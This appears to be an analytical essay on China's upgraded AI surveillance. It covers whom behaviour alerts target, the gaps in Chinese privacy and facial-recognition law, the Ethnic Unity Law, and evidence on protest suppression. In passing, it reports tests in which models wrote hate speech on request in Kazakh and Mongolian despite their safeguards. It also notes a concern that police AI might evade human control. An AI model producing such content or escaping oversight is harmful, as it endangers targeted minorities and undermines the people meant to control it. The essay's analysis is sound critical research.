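Local governments choose many of the camera sites. Article 7 of the national *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System*, reproduced in full in Backer (2025), makes county governments responsible for cameras on main roads, bridges and squares, and around important protected sites. Olcott's industry sources say the first upgraded cameras went to crowded city districts, including the areas around government buildings. Street vendors and homeless people spend much of the day in such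 places. Suppose the software wrongly flags a person once in every 2,000 hours on camera. An office worker in view for half an hour a day, 300 days a year, would be wrongly flagged about once every 13 years, while a vendor in view for ten hours a day over the same number of days would be wrongly flagged about every eight months.

The vendor also stays in one spot, which a rule about lingering would flag. Other definitions of "abnormal" single out people in less obvious ways. Police in Jinan wanted an alert when someone with a home in the city often stayed at a local hotel, which could describe a woman avoiding a violent husband. A Chinese patent document, *Important person abnormal behavior identification method based on AI visual analysis*, proposes learning the usual behaviour of a designated "key person" and scoring any departure from it. Someone with such a profile might set off an alert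 just by taking a new route home. The document describes a design and doesn't show that police use it.

Police files can also turn a trivial alert into a serious one. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2017) describes plans in the city of Weihai to combine 63 types of police data with 115 types from 43 other departments and industries, including patients' illnesses. It also retells a case from a Shandong legal newspaper. In September 2015, officers learned by text message that a man named Mai, who had a record of drug use, had checked into a hotel. They visited him and found that the authorities had once punished his sister for "endangering state security". Because of her record, the police began monitoring Mai as well.

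### People already on police lists

The Ministry of Public Security has seven categories of "focus personnel", according to Human Rights Watch. They are petitioners (such as someone complaining about a demolished house), people who "undermine stability", people involved in terrorism, major criminals, people involved with drugs, wanted persons, and people with mental health problems who "tend to cause disturbances".

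Petitioners are especially exposed because they have to visit the government offices where cameras are concentrated and because their complaints create records. Police in Weihai wanted petitioners' names and the reasons for their petitions. A tender from Tianjin described a system that could monitor "petitioners who are extremely [persistent]". Under the Chongqing patent for scoring petitioners, unemployment and homelessness would also be reasons for suspicion.

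Uyghurs can be singled out for tracking by ethnicity alone. The Tianjin tender listed "Uyghurs from South Xinjiang" among the people its system could locate and follow on a map, although Tianjin is on the other side of the country. Police in Yancheng, Jiangsu province, wanted to track vehicles registered in Xinjiang.

The evidence on Tibetans is more general. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) cites a UN special rapporteur's report that calls Tibet "a giant prison" under constant digital monitoring. Ryan and colleagues found that the Chinese state is paying for language models to monitor text, video and audio in Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian and Korean, because DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle these languages poorly. If police use a model before it is good enough, its mistranslations will mainly affect speakers of those languages.

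A Shandong system called "Morning at 8" targeted people with criminal records, among others. It sent officers a daily message about people of interest who had entered their area. It also identified places where ethnic minorities and people with criminal records gathered, and this information guided patrols. Such patrols can create the same feedback loop as crime forecasts.

Local rules for people with mental illness mix care with policing. Nanjing's municipal government requires every community to have a care group that includes a local police officer, a health worker, relatives and a "grid worker", who monitors a small block of homes. Higher-level groups, which also include police, guide daily screening, joint visits and the exchange of information about people with severe disorders. These visits may get someone treatment before a crisis, but they also give the police medical information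 that could affect how they respond to a later alert. Article 4 of Chongqing's mental health regulation, adopted in November 2024, bans discrimination and protects patients' privacy, except where official duties require disclosure. The China Media Project reports that since early 2025, several Chinese institutions have been developing AI systems that use grid workers' information.

Evidence about migrant workers consists mostly of plans. The Henan proposal put them in the same "focus groups" as parolees, and the Shandong messages drew on people's home towns. Police in Gansu and Jinan wanted different versions of an alert for anyone entering a district for the first time, which would flag new arrivals simply for coming to work. *Ethnic Unity Law Enforces Mandatory Assimilation* (Nye, 2026) notes that Article 24 of a law in force since July 2026 provides for cross-regional "population mobility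 service platforms" and data sharing. Nye expects the state to use them to track and steer the migration of minorities. They could also help migrants find work, and how they are used will depend on who has access to the data.

### Human Rights Watch's argument

Human Rights Watch wants China to stop building these platforms until it has meaningful privacy rights and an accountable police force. It cites the international standard that police may collect personal data only when this is necessary to deal with a real threat and is the least intrusive way to do so. China has signed but not ratified the treaty containing that standard. The organisation argues that a platform storing the movements and purchases of hundreds of millions of people breaches the standard because almost none of them are suspected of anything.

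The organisation also objects to suspicion by association. Jinan's system would let officers search for anyone who had been to internet cafes with a "person of concern" more than twice, or had travelled with one twice. Such searches weaken the presumption of innocence and give people a reason to avoid one another. People who fear that the police will analyse every post may stop writing what they think. The predictive platform in Xinjiang flagged people for lawful behaviour. Maya Wang called such technology a "pseudoscientific fig leaf" for repression, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s big data policing platform ‘arbitrarily’ targets Uygurs in Xinjiang*.

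Most of this argument holds whether or not the software works, because an accurate system would help police find a petitioner's friends faster and an inaccurate one would send them to strangers. But the evidence is narrower than the conclusion. The 2017 analysis relied mainly on tenders from Shandong, Jiangsu and Tianjin, which show what police wanted to buy. Human Rights Watch itself noted that other departments resisted sharing data and that few officers could analyse it.

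The sources that support the organisation's view are also less independent than they look. Olcott quotes Wang, who reviewed the report by Ryan and colleagues, which the Human Rights Foundation paid for. But the Tianjin tender is a police document, and its reference to Uyghurs doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

### What the public gains

Olcott's claim that the existing network speeds up responses to fires and floods is plausible even without figures, because a camera may show smoke or a rising river before anyone calls. A city could test this by comparing the time between the start of a fire and the first call in districts with and without alerts. Using the network this way also requires no information about individuals.

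The evidence is better for road safety, though it comes from simpler machines. A 2010 Cochrane review of 35 speed camera studies found that crashes causing death or serious injury fell by 11 to 44 percent near the cameras. Many of the studies had weaknesses, but nearly all found a reduction. Drivers slow down because they expect a fine. An alert about erratic driving helps only if an officer reaches the car in time, and the review doesn't cover that.

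Suicide prevention is the strongest humane argument for behaviour alerts. In a 2015 review of studies of suicide hotspots, Jane Pirkis and colleagues found that measures that made it more likely someone would step in, such as cameras and patrols, were associated with a fall in suicides of about 47 percent. None of the studies tested these measures on their own, so some of the fall may have come from barriers or helpline signs at the same sites. Barriers and other ways of blocking access reduced suicides by about 91 percent. A town with one dangerous bridge might therefore save more lives with a higher railing than with cameras, which make more sense if the town has too many bridges to fence.

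Hikvision told the Financial Times that its products digitise routine tasks, which fits the comment from Hangzhou about saving time. It also said they "record the objective, real world". That is fair as a description of a camera, but someone still decides where to point it, which features to register and whose file to open afterwards, and police can use the same recording to find a lost child or follow a petitioner.

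Police could keep the alerts for bridges, fires and dangerous driving without connecting them to lists of petitioners or Uyghurs, so these public benefits don't justify the whole system.

### What Chinese law allows

Three sets of rules cover most of the data. The regulation on public video systems took effect on 1 April 2025, and China's State Council presented it as a way to protect both privacy and public security. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) took effect on 1 June. Both build on the country's general privacy statute, the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). The Ethnic Unity Law of 2026 mainly adds duties to monitor and report.

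| | Who may see the data | How long it is kept | Learning of or contesting an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video regulation | Authorised staff (Art. 16), state bodies on official duty (Art. 20), the person filmed in some cases (Art. 21) | At least 30 days, then deletion once it has served its purpose (Art. 17) | No duty to tell people about alerts; complaints about police abuse (Art. 25) |
| Facial recognition measures | Users with authorisation (Art. 14) | No longer than the purpose requires (Art. 8) | Notice before use, with exceptions (Art. 5); complaints (Art. 17) |
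| Personal Information Protection Law | State bodies, within their legal duties (Art. 34) | Until the purpose is achieved (Art. 47) | Access, correction and lawsuits (Arts. 45, 46, 50), with exceptions |
| Ethnic Unity Law | Authorities that receive reports from online platforms (Art. 31) | Platforms must keep records; no period given (Art. 31) | No procedure for risk warnings (Art. 52) |

The video regulation sets some real limits. Article 8 bans cameras in hotel rooms, dormitories, toilets and changing rooms. Article 16 requires operators to record who viewed footage and why. Fines reach 20,000 yuan, which might deter a small hotel. But the police, who use the system, also supervise all of it under Article 5. When officers abuse it, Article 32 leaves their punishment to higher-ranking police or other authorities. Article 20 limits state bodies to their legal powers but doesn't itself require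 a court order.

The 30 days in Article 17 are a minimum, and the police can keep footage longer if they still need it or another law allows it. It is also unclear whether the rule covers data produced by software that analyses behaviour, because Article 2 describes systems that collect, transmit, display and store video, and the regulation does not mention such software. If police delete a recording but keep its embedding, the alert and an officer's note, they may have complied with Article 17 while keeping the information that matters most to the person concerned.

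The facial recognition measures have a similar gap. They apply to technology that tells people apart by their faces, so a search for a red hat is not covered until someone runs a face match on the result. Article 13 allows facial recognition cameras in public spaces only where public security requires them, and the cameras must be clearly signposted. Article 15 requires anyone who stores facial data on 100,000 people to register with the authorities. But Article 2 exempts research and algorithm training. Wang Xiaohong, the minister whose directive Olcott describes, and the head of the Cyberspace Administration signed the measures.

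Rules about access also have to work in practice. Annahar's *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* reports that the researcher behind NetAskari opened an unsecured Chinese police dashboard and found files on almost every foreign journalist based in Beijing around 2021, including one on himself. The files included passport photographs and private phone numbers.

### Could a person find out about an alert?

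Suppose a petitioner waits outside a government office for 20 minutes. The software flags him for lingering, and an officer opens his petition file. Article 13 of the video regulation requires a visible sign about the cameras, but no article requires anyone to tell him about the alert. Article 21 lets him view footage of himself only to protect someone's life, health or property, and only if the operator agrees.

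The privacy law covers state bodies under Article 33, and Article 45 lets him request a copy of his data. They can refuse if providing it would hinder their duties, because Article 45 extends to such requests an exception that Article 35 makes for notice. Article 46 gives him the right to correct a false record, but he can hardly discover the error without seeing the file. If the police reject his request, Article 50 requires them to give reasons and allows him to sue. A court would then have to decide how much secrecy the police need. If the police detain him, he can challenge the detention, but the court would consider whether it was lawful, not why the software flagged him.

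Article 24 lets people refuse a decision that has a major effect on them if it was made by automated means alone. The rule probably doesn't apply if an officer glances at the alert before acting.

In 2017 Human Rights Watch wrote that people had no way to learn that they were "focus personnel" or to contest it. The 2021 law formally gives them some ways to do so, but its exceptions are so broad that in most cases people probably still have none. Written limits also did little in Xinjiang, where Human Rights Watch studied the police app and concluded that many, and perhaps all, of the practices appeared to break Chinese law.

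### The Ethnic Unity Law

The Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress took effect on 1 July 2026. *Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress Comparison* (Changhao Wei, 2026) compares its drafts with the final text. Article 31 forbids material that harms ethnic unity, such as ethnic hatred, and requires online platforms to remove it, keep records and report it. Article 51 calls for stronger technological support in governing ethnic affairs. Article 52 directs authorities at every level to screen for major risks "in the ethnic field", assess them and give early warning.

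Article 52 doesn't mention cameras or AI, and it doesn't define a major risk. Amnesty International's *China* (2026) similarly calls the terms of the ban on undermining ethnic unity "broad and undefined". Software can't resolve that vagueness. If a crowd gathers outside a school to object to lessons in Mandarin, somebody has to decide whether this is a complaint about education or an ethnic risk.

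Article 57 pushes officials towards the second answer, because they face discipline if they neglect their duties under the law or fail to stop violations promptly. An official may be punished for ignoring a warning that proves correct, but the article sets no penalty for acting on a false one.

Beijing says the law is meant to build a sense of "national community", according to Alcott Wei's *Why China's ethnic unity law marks a shift towards assimilation* (2026). Article 59 gives minorities some protection by providing for warnings to employers and businesses that discriminate by ethnicity. However, it covers discrimination in jobs, goods and services and other discrimination that existing laws already ban, and it doesn't specifically address police systems that search for people by ethnic group. Human Rights Watch warned in *China* (2025) that the draft law would provide a legal framework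 for existing repression.

*AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) discusses AI's part in this in the most detail. Lopez and Ottinger argue that a law this broad needs AI, because people couldn't check so much material, but that AI policing is weaker than many assume. In their tests, models still wrote hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian, which shows that the models' safeguards work poorly in those languages. The tests are weaker evidence about surveillance, because a model that fails to refuse a request might still recognise hate speech in someone else's post, and the police may have better models than the public does. Their conclusion still fits Ryan and colleagues' finding that most commercial models are inadequate for this work.

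### Similar tools elsewhere

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Chinese law has no such ban. The Guizhou patent, which would rate people by their traits and emotional states, comes close to what the Act forbids. Police in the EU may still use AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, so the ban's reach will depend largely on how strictly courts read "solely". The ban doesn't cover forecasts about places or alerts about crowds or people on bridges, because these don't predict whether a particular person will commit a crime.

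European police can also refuse to show people their files when disclosure would harm an investigation, but EU law then lets the person ask an independent data protection authority to check whether the police handled the data lawfully. The main difference from the Chinese procedure is that the petitioner in the example has no comparable independent body to turn to.

Europe uses behaviour alerts too. A 2023 French law allowed police and transport security staff to try such software around the time of the Paris Olympics. The software was designed to detect eight kinds of event, including crowd surges, abandoned objects and people in forbidden areas. The law ruled out face recognition and required an evaluation, which found that results varied widely by task and were poor for abandoned objects. China has published no comparable assessment of its alerts.

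A camera shown at a police fair in South Korea in October 2025 recognises a stalker outside a victim's home and alerts the victim's smartwatch and the emergency line, according to Financial News' *CCTV Analyzes Stalker Behavior and Alerts Police* (2025). Like a Chinese blacklist, it targets a particular person, but its purpose is to protect someone that person has already threatened.

American police search camera footage by description with tools such as Flock's, and no federal law bans predictive policing. False alerts have caused harm in the United States as well. In October 2025 a gun-detection system at a school near Baltimore mistook a teenager's crisp packet for a weapon. Security staff reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal didn't know it had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer. Armed officers then handcuffed the boy.

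The public learned about that case within days. Public records requests have also exposed logs of searches on Flock's cameras, including a Texas officer's search for a woman who had had an abortion. Article 16 of China's video regulation requires a similar log, with the reason for each viewing and the name of the person who asked. The regulation gives neither the people in the footage nor journalists a right to read the log.

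## Does the upgrade strengthen the state's control?

Chinese law does little to stop police from watching people in public, but the number of staff required has limited how much they can do. The upgrade could ease that shortage even if the software can't forecast anything, and Olcott writes that it already lets the state follow people with less human labour. Whether this gives the state more control depends on what police need besides the capacity to watch people.

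### What automation saves

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American company that makes the Claude models, states the claim most broadly. It argues that authoritarian rule has historically depended on human enforcers and that powerful AI may end that. Ryan and colleagues write that AI is turning Chinese state control into a "precision instrument". One of them, Nathan Attrill, said that AI lets the party "monitor more people, more closely, with less effort", according to the Californian broadcaster KION.

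Simple arithmetic supports them. Automation removes most of the work of watching video, but not the work that follows an alert. Yaodu's 175 cameras would produce 4,200 hours of video a day. If one person can watch 16 screens at once, watching it all live would take 33 eight-hour shifts a day. In the earlier base-rate example, software reduced the same video to about 177 alerts, which one operator could check in half an hour. But if officers went to the scene of every alert and each visit took 30 minutes, the visits would fill 11 shifts.

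In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese prefectures, the level of government between province and county. They found that police hiring was lower one year after a department bought face recognition, and that desk officers made up a larger share of new recruits. This fits the idea that software replaces patrols, but departments that already expected to hire fewer people may have been more likely to buy the software.

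In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Weber (2025) of the German Council on Foreign Relations describes police in command centres viewing data that AI has already sorted, and expects language models to take over much of the command work too. In March 2025 the computer maker Lenovo introduced a city management system, starting in Yichang and Wuyishan, that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. Weber imagines such a system identifying everyone at a protest and keeping them off public transport for two days.

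That scenario is hypothetical. In the two Lenovo cities, people still set the goals and approve crucial decisions, and Chinese police robots may identify suspicious behaviour but not arrest anyone. Ryan and colleagues are more cautious in their chapter on policing than in their summary, describing the use of generative AI in "city brains" as "still in relatively early stages".

Online censorship is more automated than the policing of street protests, because software can delete a post, while someone has to go to a protest in person. But when Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements, they found that companies still hire people to judge satire, coded language and shifts in what is politically sensitive. They expect better models to reduce this need, and they are probably right.

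Anthropic has a commercial interest in its argument. It wants the US government to tighten export controls on chips and to stop Chinese firms from training models on the output of American ones, and both measures would hold back its competitors. The paper doesn't estimate how many police officers a model could replace. Its main example is Xinjiang, where it says technology allowed repression on a scale that humans alone could not achieve. But the predictive platform there also created work for officials, who had to find, question or detain the 24,412 residents it named in one week of 2017.

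Tighter export controls on the most advanced chips might slow projects such as Geedge's, which ran short of processors for profiling people. But they would do little to stop police using Hikvision's text search, which runs on a video recorder, or a version of DeepSeek that a police office can run on a single workstation.

### Informants and home visits

Minxin Pei, who told Olcott that the old camera network was reactive, argues in *The Sentinel State* (2023) that the party's strength in surveillance comes mainly from people. The formal agencies are small, he says in an interview about the book, also titled *The Sentinel State* (The Diplomat, 2024). China has about two million uniformed police and probably about 100,000 domestic security agents, or one agent for every 14,000 people. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had 91,000 full-time officers, or about one for every 170 people.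 At that ratio, China would need 8.4 million agents.

Informants make up much of the difference. In an interview with the journalist Cheung (2024), *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State*, Pei estimates that party bodies and the police use up to 15 million of them. Only about 3 percent of what the largest group reports is "enemy intelligence", such as a dissident's plans. The rest tells officials about possible trouble in society. The total is uncertain because Pei worked largely from yearbooks that local governments publish, but these are official records that were not written for foreign researchers.

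An informant can hear about plans that a camera can't record. If factory workers agree in the evening to protest the next morning, a colleague in the room could tell the police that night, before the cameras at the gate recorded any sign of the protest.

Pei says phone tracking makes the Chinese system much more powerful than the Stasi, because the police in Shanghai can locate a visitor from Beijing as soon as the visitor's phone is on. But he also calls the technology rigid and easy to defeat, for example with a mask or a hat. The upgrade weakens that objection, since an officer can now search for a masked man by the colour of his coat, though the officer still won't know the man's name.

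Weber agrees with Pei that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door, but expects machines to take over this work too. In March 2025 a police bureau in Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot, which works with drones, four-legged robots and driverless cars. This pilot, in one of China's most technologically advanced cities, is weak evidence that machines will replace the millions of people who now do this work across the country.

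The authorities keep watch on roughly 1 percent of the population, or about 14 million people, and Pei thinks an economic crisis that raised the share to 2 percent could overwhelm them. Software could add another 14 million names to a database with little work, but visits would still take officers' time. Visiting each additional person for an hour twice a year would take about 16,000 full-time officers, which the police could probably manage. Visiting for an hour every week would take about 400,000, a fifth of the uniformed force. So Pei's warning holds only if the police want to watch the additional people closely.

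More information doesn't help if officials are slow to act on it. Pei says the protests of November 2022 surprised Beijing partly because they broke out on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty. Officials in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from the capital. Weber gives an example from Henan province in 2024, when tens of thousands of students began cycling 65 kilometres overnight from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng for breakfast. The authorities could watch the rides for weeks with cameras and drones, so an alert about a growing crowd would have given them no new information. They let the rides continue, then abruptly stopped them in November when bicycles blocked the highway.

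Researchers could also test Pei's thesis abroad. In the China Leadership Monitor, he argues that governments that buy Chinese equipment will get better at watching their citizens but won't match China, because they can't import the Communist Party. If a country without such a party achieved similar control after buying the equipment, he would be wrong that the party matters more than the technology.

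### What Beijing can see

Local officials often have reasons to hide trouble from their superiors. The AI programme, which Rinaldi and Mei call "a workaround, not a restructuring", is supposed to give the central authorities a better view of what happens at lower levels.

Weber says this appeals to the central government because news of a riot normally passes through several layers of officials, each of whom may play it down to avoid punishment. A shared video platform lets senior officials see the footage themselves. Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei province, with about 109 million people, already share data, as do Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, with 174 million. Weber says the party can monitor these two groups, which together hold a fifth of China's population, through "a single pair of screens".

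Nobody can watch 283 million people on two screens, so software has to select what appears there. Local governments choose many of the camera sites and can influence the software's settings. If Beijing judged counties by how many crowd alerts they report, an official could make a county look much calmer by raising the alert threshold from 50 people to 200.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that such distortion is built into authoritarian government. Local officials suppress alerts when Beijing wants stability and exaggerate them when it wants vigilance. The paper's best example is from Henan in 2022. During the pandemic, a phone app meant to serve national health policy gave everyone a colour code, and a red code could stop a person from travelling. After a scandal at several rural banks, local officials reportedly protected themselves by turning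 depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest.

Rinaldi and Mei warn that the AI programme may create new vulnerabilities as it removes old ones. Weber suggests, for example, that police may come to trust systems they don't understand. Citizens may also start blaming Beijing for local abuses, since a government that sees everything can't claim it didn't know. This would matter because the party has long protected its central leaders by letting people complain about local officials. Weber has no survey evidence that attitudes are changing, so for now this is only a reasonable guess. Weber also fears that police AI might evade human control, but gives no case of this in China.

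Anastasopoulos and Lian call a perfect police state "mathematically out of reach". Wherever the police set the threshold for calling someone risky, they will catch some innocent people, who may become angry, or miss some real opponents. Better software can reduce both kinds of error, but it can't remove the trade-off between them.

The argument also depends on the assumption that false alarms harm the state. In Xinjiang, officials detained huge numbers of people on very weak evidence, and the detainees had almost no way to hold the authorities accountable. The state faced much more serious consequences when rigid Covid controls angered residents of Shanghai and Beijing, and it abandoned most of the controls within weeks of the protests. So the choice of threshold probably restrains the police more in dealing with the urban majority than with a minority that is already isolated.

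### Selling to the police

The companies that supply these systems have a strong incentive to exaggerate what they can do. At the Beijing conference that The New York Times attended, a researcher from the Ministry of Public Security said robots could reduce the need for street patrols by detecting things such as protest banners. A representative of iFlytek said its software could infer that callers were discussing a crime even when they avoided the usual words. Another firm offered smart door locks that detect unauthorised occupants and meters that flag unusual electricity use, which was also a ground for suspicion in Xinjiang.

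SDIC Intelligence, a state-owned company at the conference, had sold some of this technology. It had won a $2 million contract to help the city of Dongguan profile mobile phone users by their movements, deliveries and contact lists, and had sold a county in south-western China a $200,000 platform for analysing where people go and when. These contracts are better evidence than a sales talk but, like the camera tenders, they don't show that the products work.

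Exaggeration may even help the state. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, who studies AI and surveillance at the University of California San Diego, told the newspaper that surveillance can work as intended even if it isn't very accurate, because people who believe they are being watched will think twice before doing anything the government might dislike. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is looking. They add that the bluff can fail once people see the system make mistakes, and that frightened citizens hide their grievances from the government.

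The record of protest suggests that the bluff isn't very effective. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites China Dissent Monitor figures showing that public dissent has continued to rise as digital surveillance has deepened. People still protest about unpaid wages, seized land and polluted water. But Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge that the figures can't show how many protests there would have been without the surveillance. A weaker economy could have led to more protests even if cameras deterred some.

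### Protest where police had face recognition

*AI-tocracy* comes closest to separating these effects. Beraja and colleagues collected 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news articles and compared them with police contracts awarded to face recognition companies.

They first asked whether unrest leads police to buy more. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread in a set of figures), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. But a third factor, such as rapid economic growth, might increase both unrest and spending.

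The researchers used the weather to get round this problem. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather in the street, but it doesn't give the police a direct reason to buy software. The researchers combined 18 weather measurements, such as rain, wind and visibility, with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, and used a statistical procedure to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. When they used only the unrest that these combinations predicted, the estimate rose to about 0.38. But the procedure divides the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 divisions was 0.24, which is the safer figure. Either way, police seem to buy face recognition in response to unrest.

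Measuring the effect on later unrest was harder because police buy the most software where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the software look as if it caused protests. The researchers asked whether the same weather that favours protest led to less unrest in places that already had more face recognition. In a prefecture with an average amount of face recognition, a one-standard-deviation change towards such weather was associated with about 17 more unrest events in a quarter. Where police had one standard deviation more face recognition, the increase was about 13.

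| One standard deviation more of | Change in the effect of protest-prone weather |
|---|---|
| Police face recognition | −25% |
| Police face recognition combined with cameras | −62% |
| Cameras alone | No clear reduction |
| Face recognition companies' contracts with other public bodies | −5%, too small to distinguish from zero |

Contracts with schools and hospitals, shown in the last row, did not have a similar effect, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect well-run cities having both more technology and fewer protests. The result also changed little when the researchers took account of earlier police hiring.

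The size of the effect is uncertain. With all the study's economic controls included, the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 2 to 54 percent. In quarters with average weather, more face recognition made almost no difference, so the software seems to have dampened surges of unrest without lowering its usual level. Only a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. Prefectures averaged 2.4 events per quarter, with a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few very restless places probably have a large influence on the result. The weather was random, but the police chose where to buy face recognition, and controls can't fully rule out that those places differed in other ways. The researchers don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

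The 25 percent figure does not apply to language models. Face recognition can turn a picture of a protester into a name, and the police can then visit that person, which friends and colleagues will hear about. A text search can find someone in a particular coat, and a behaviour alert can detect a crowd, but the police still need a face match or phone records to identify anyone. An LLM that drafts reports is even less directly involved in policing protests.

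The study also covers a period when many police forces were first acquiring face recognition. By 2026 they had used it for years, so a new search tool adds to a system that can already identify many people. Protesters have also adapted, and the data end in 2020, two years before the protests against the Covid restrictions.

One result does suggest that the upgrade could strengthen the state's control. Extra cameras alone had no clear effect on unrest, but cameras combined with software to analyse the pictures had the largest effect in the study. Many towns now have cameras without such software, and far more video than anyone can watch. They are buying software to analyse it.
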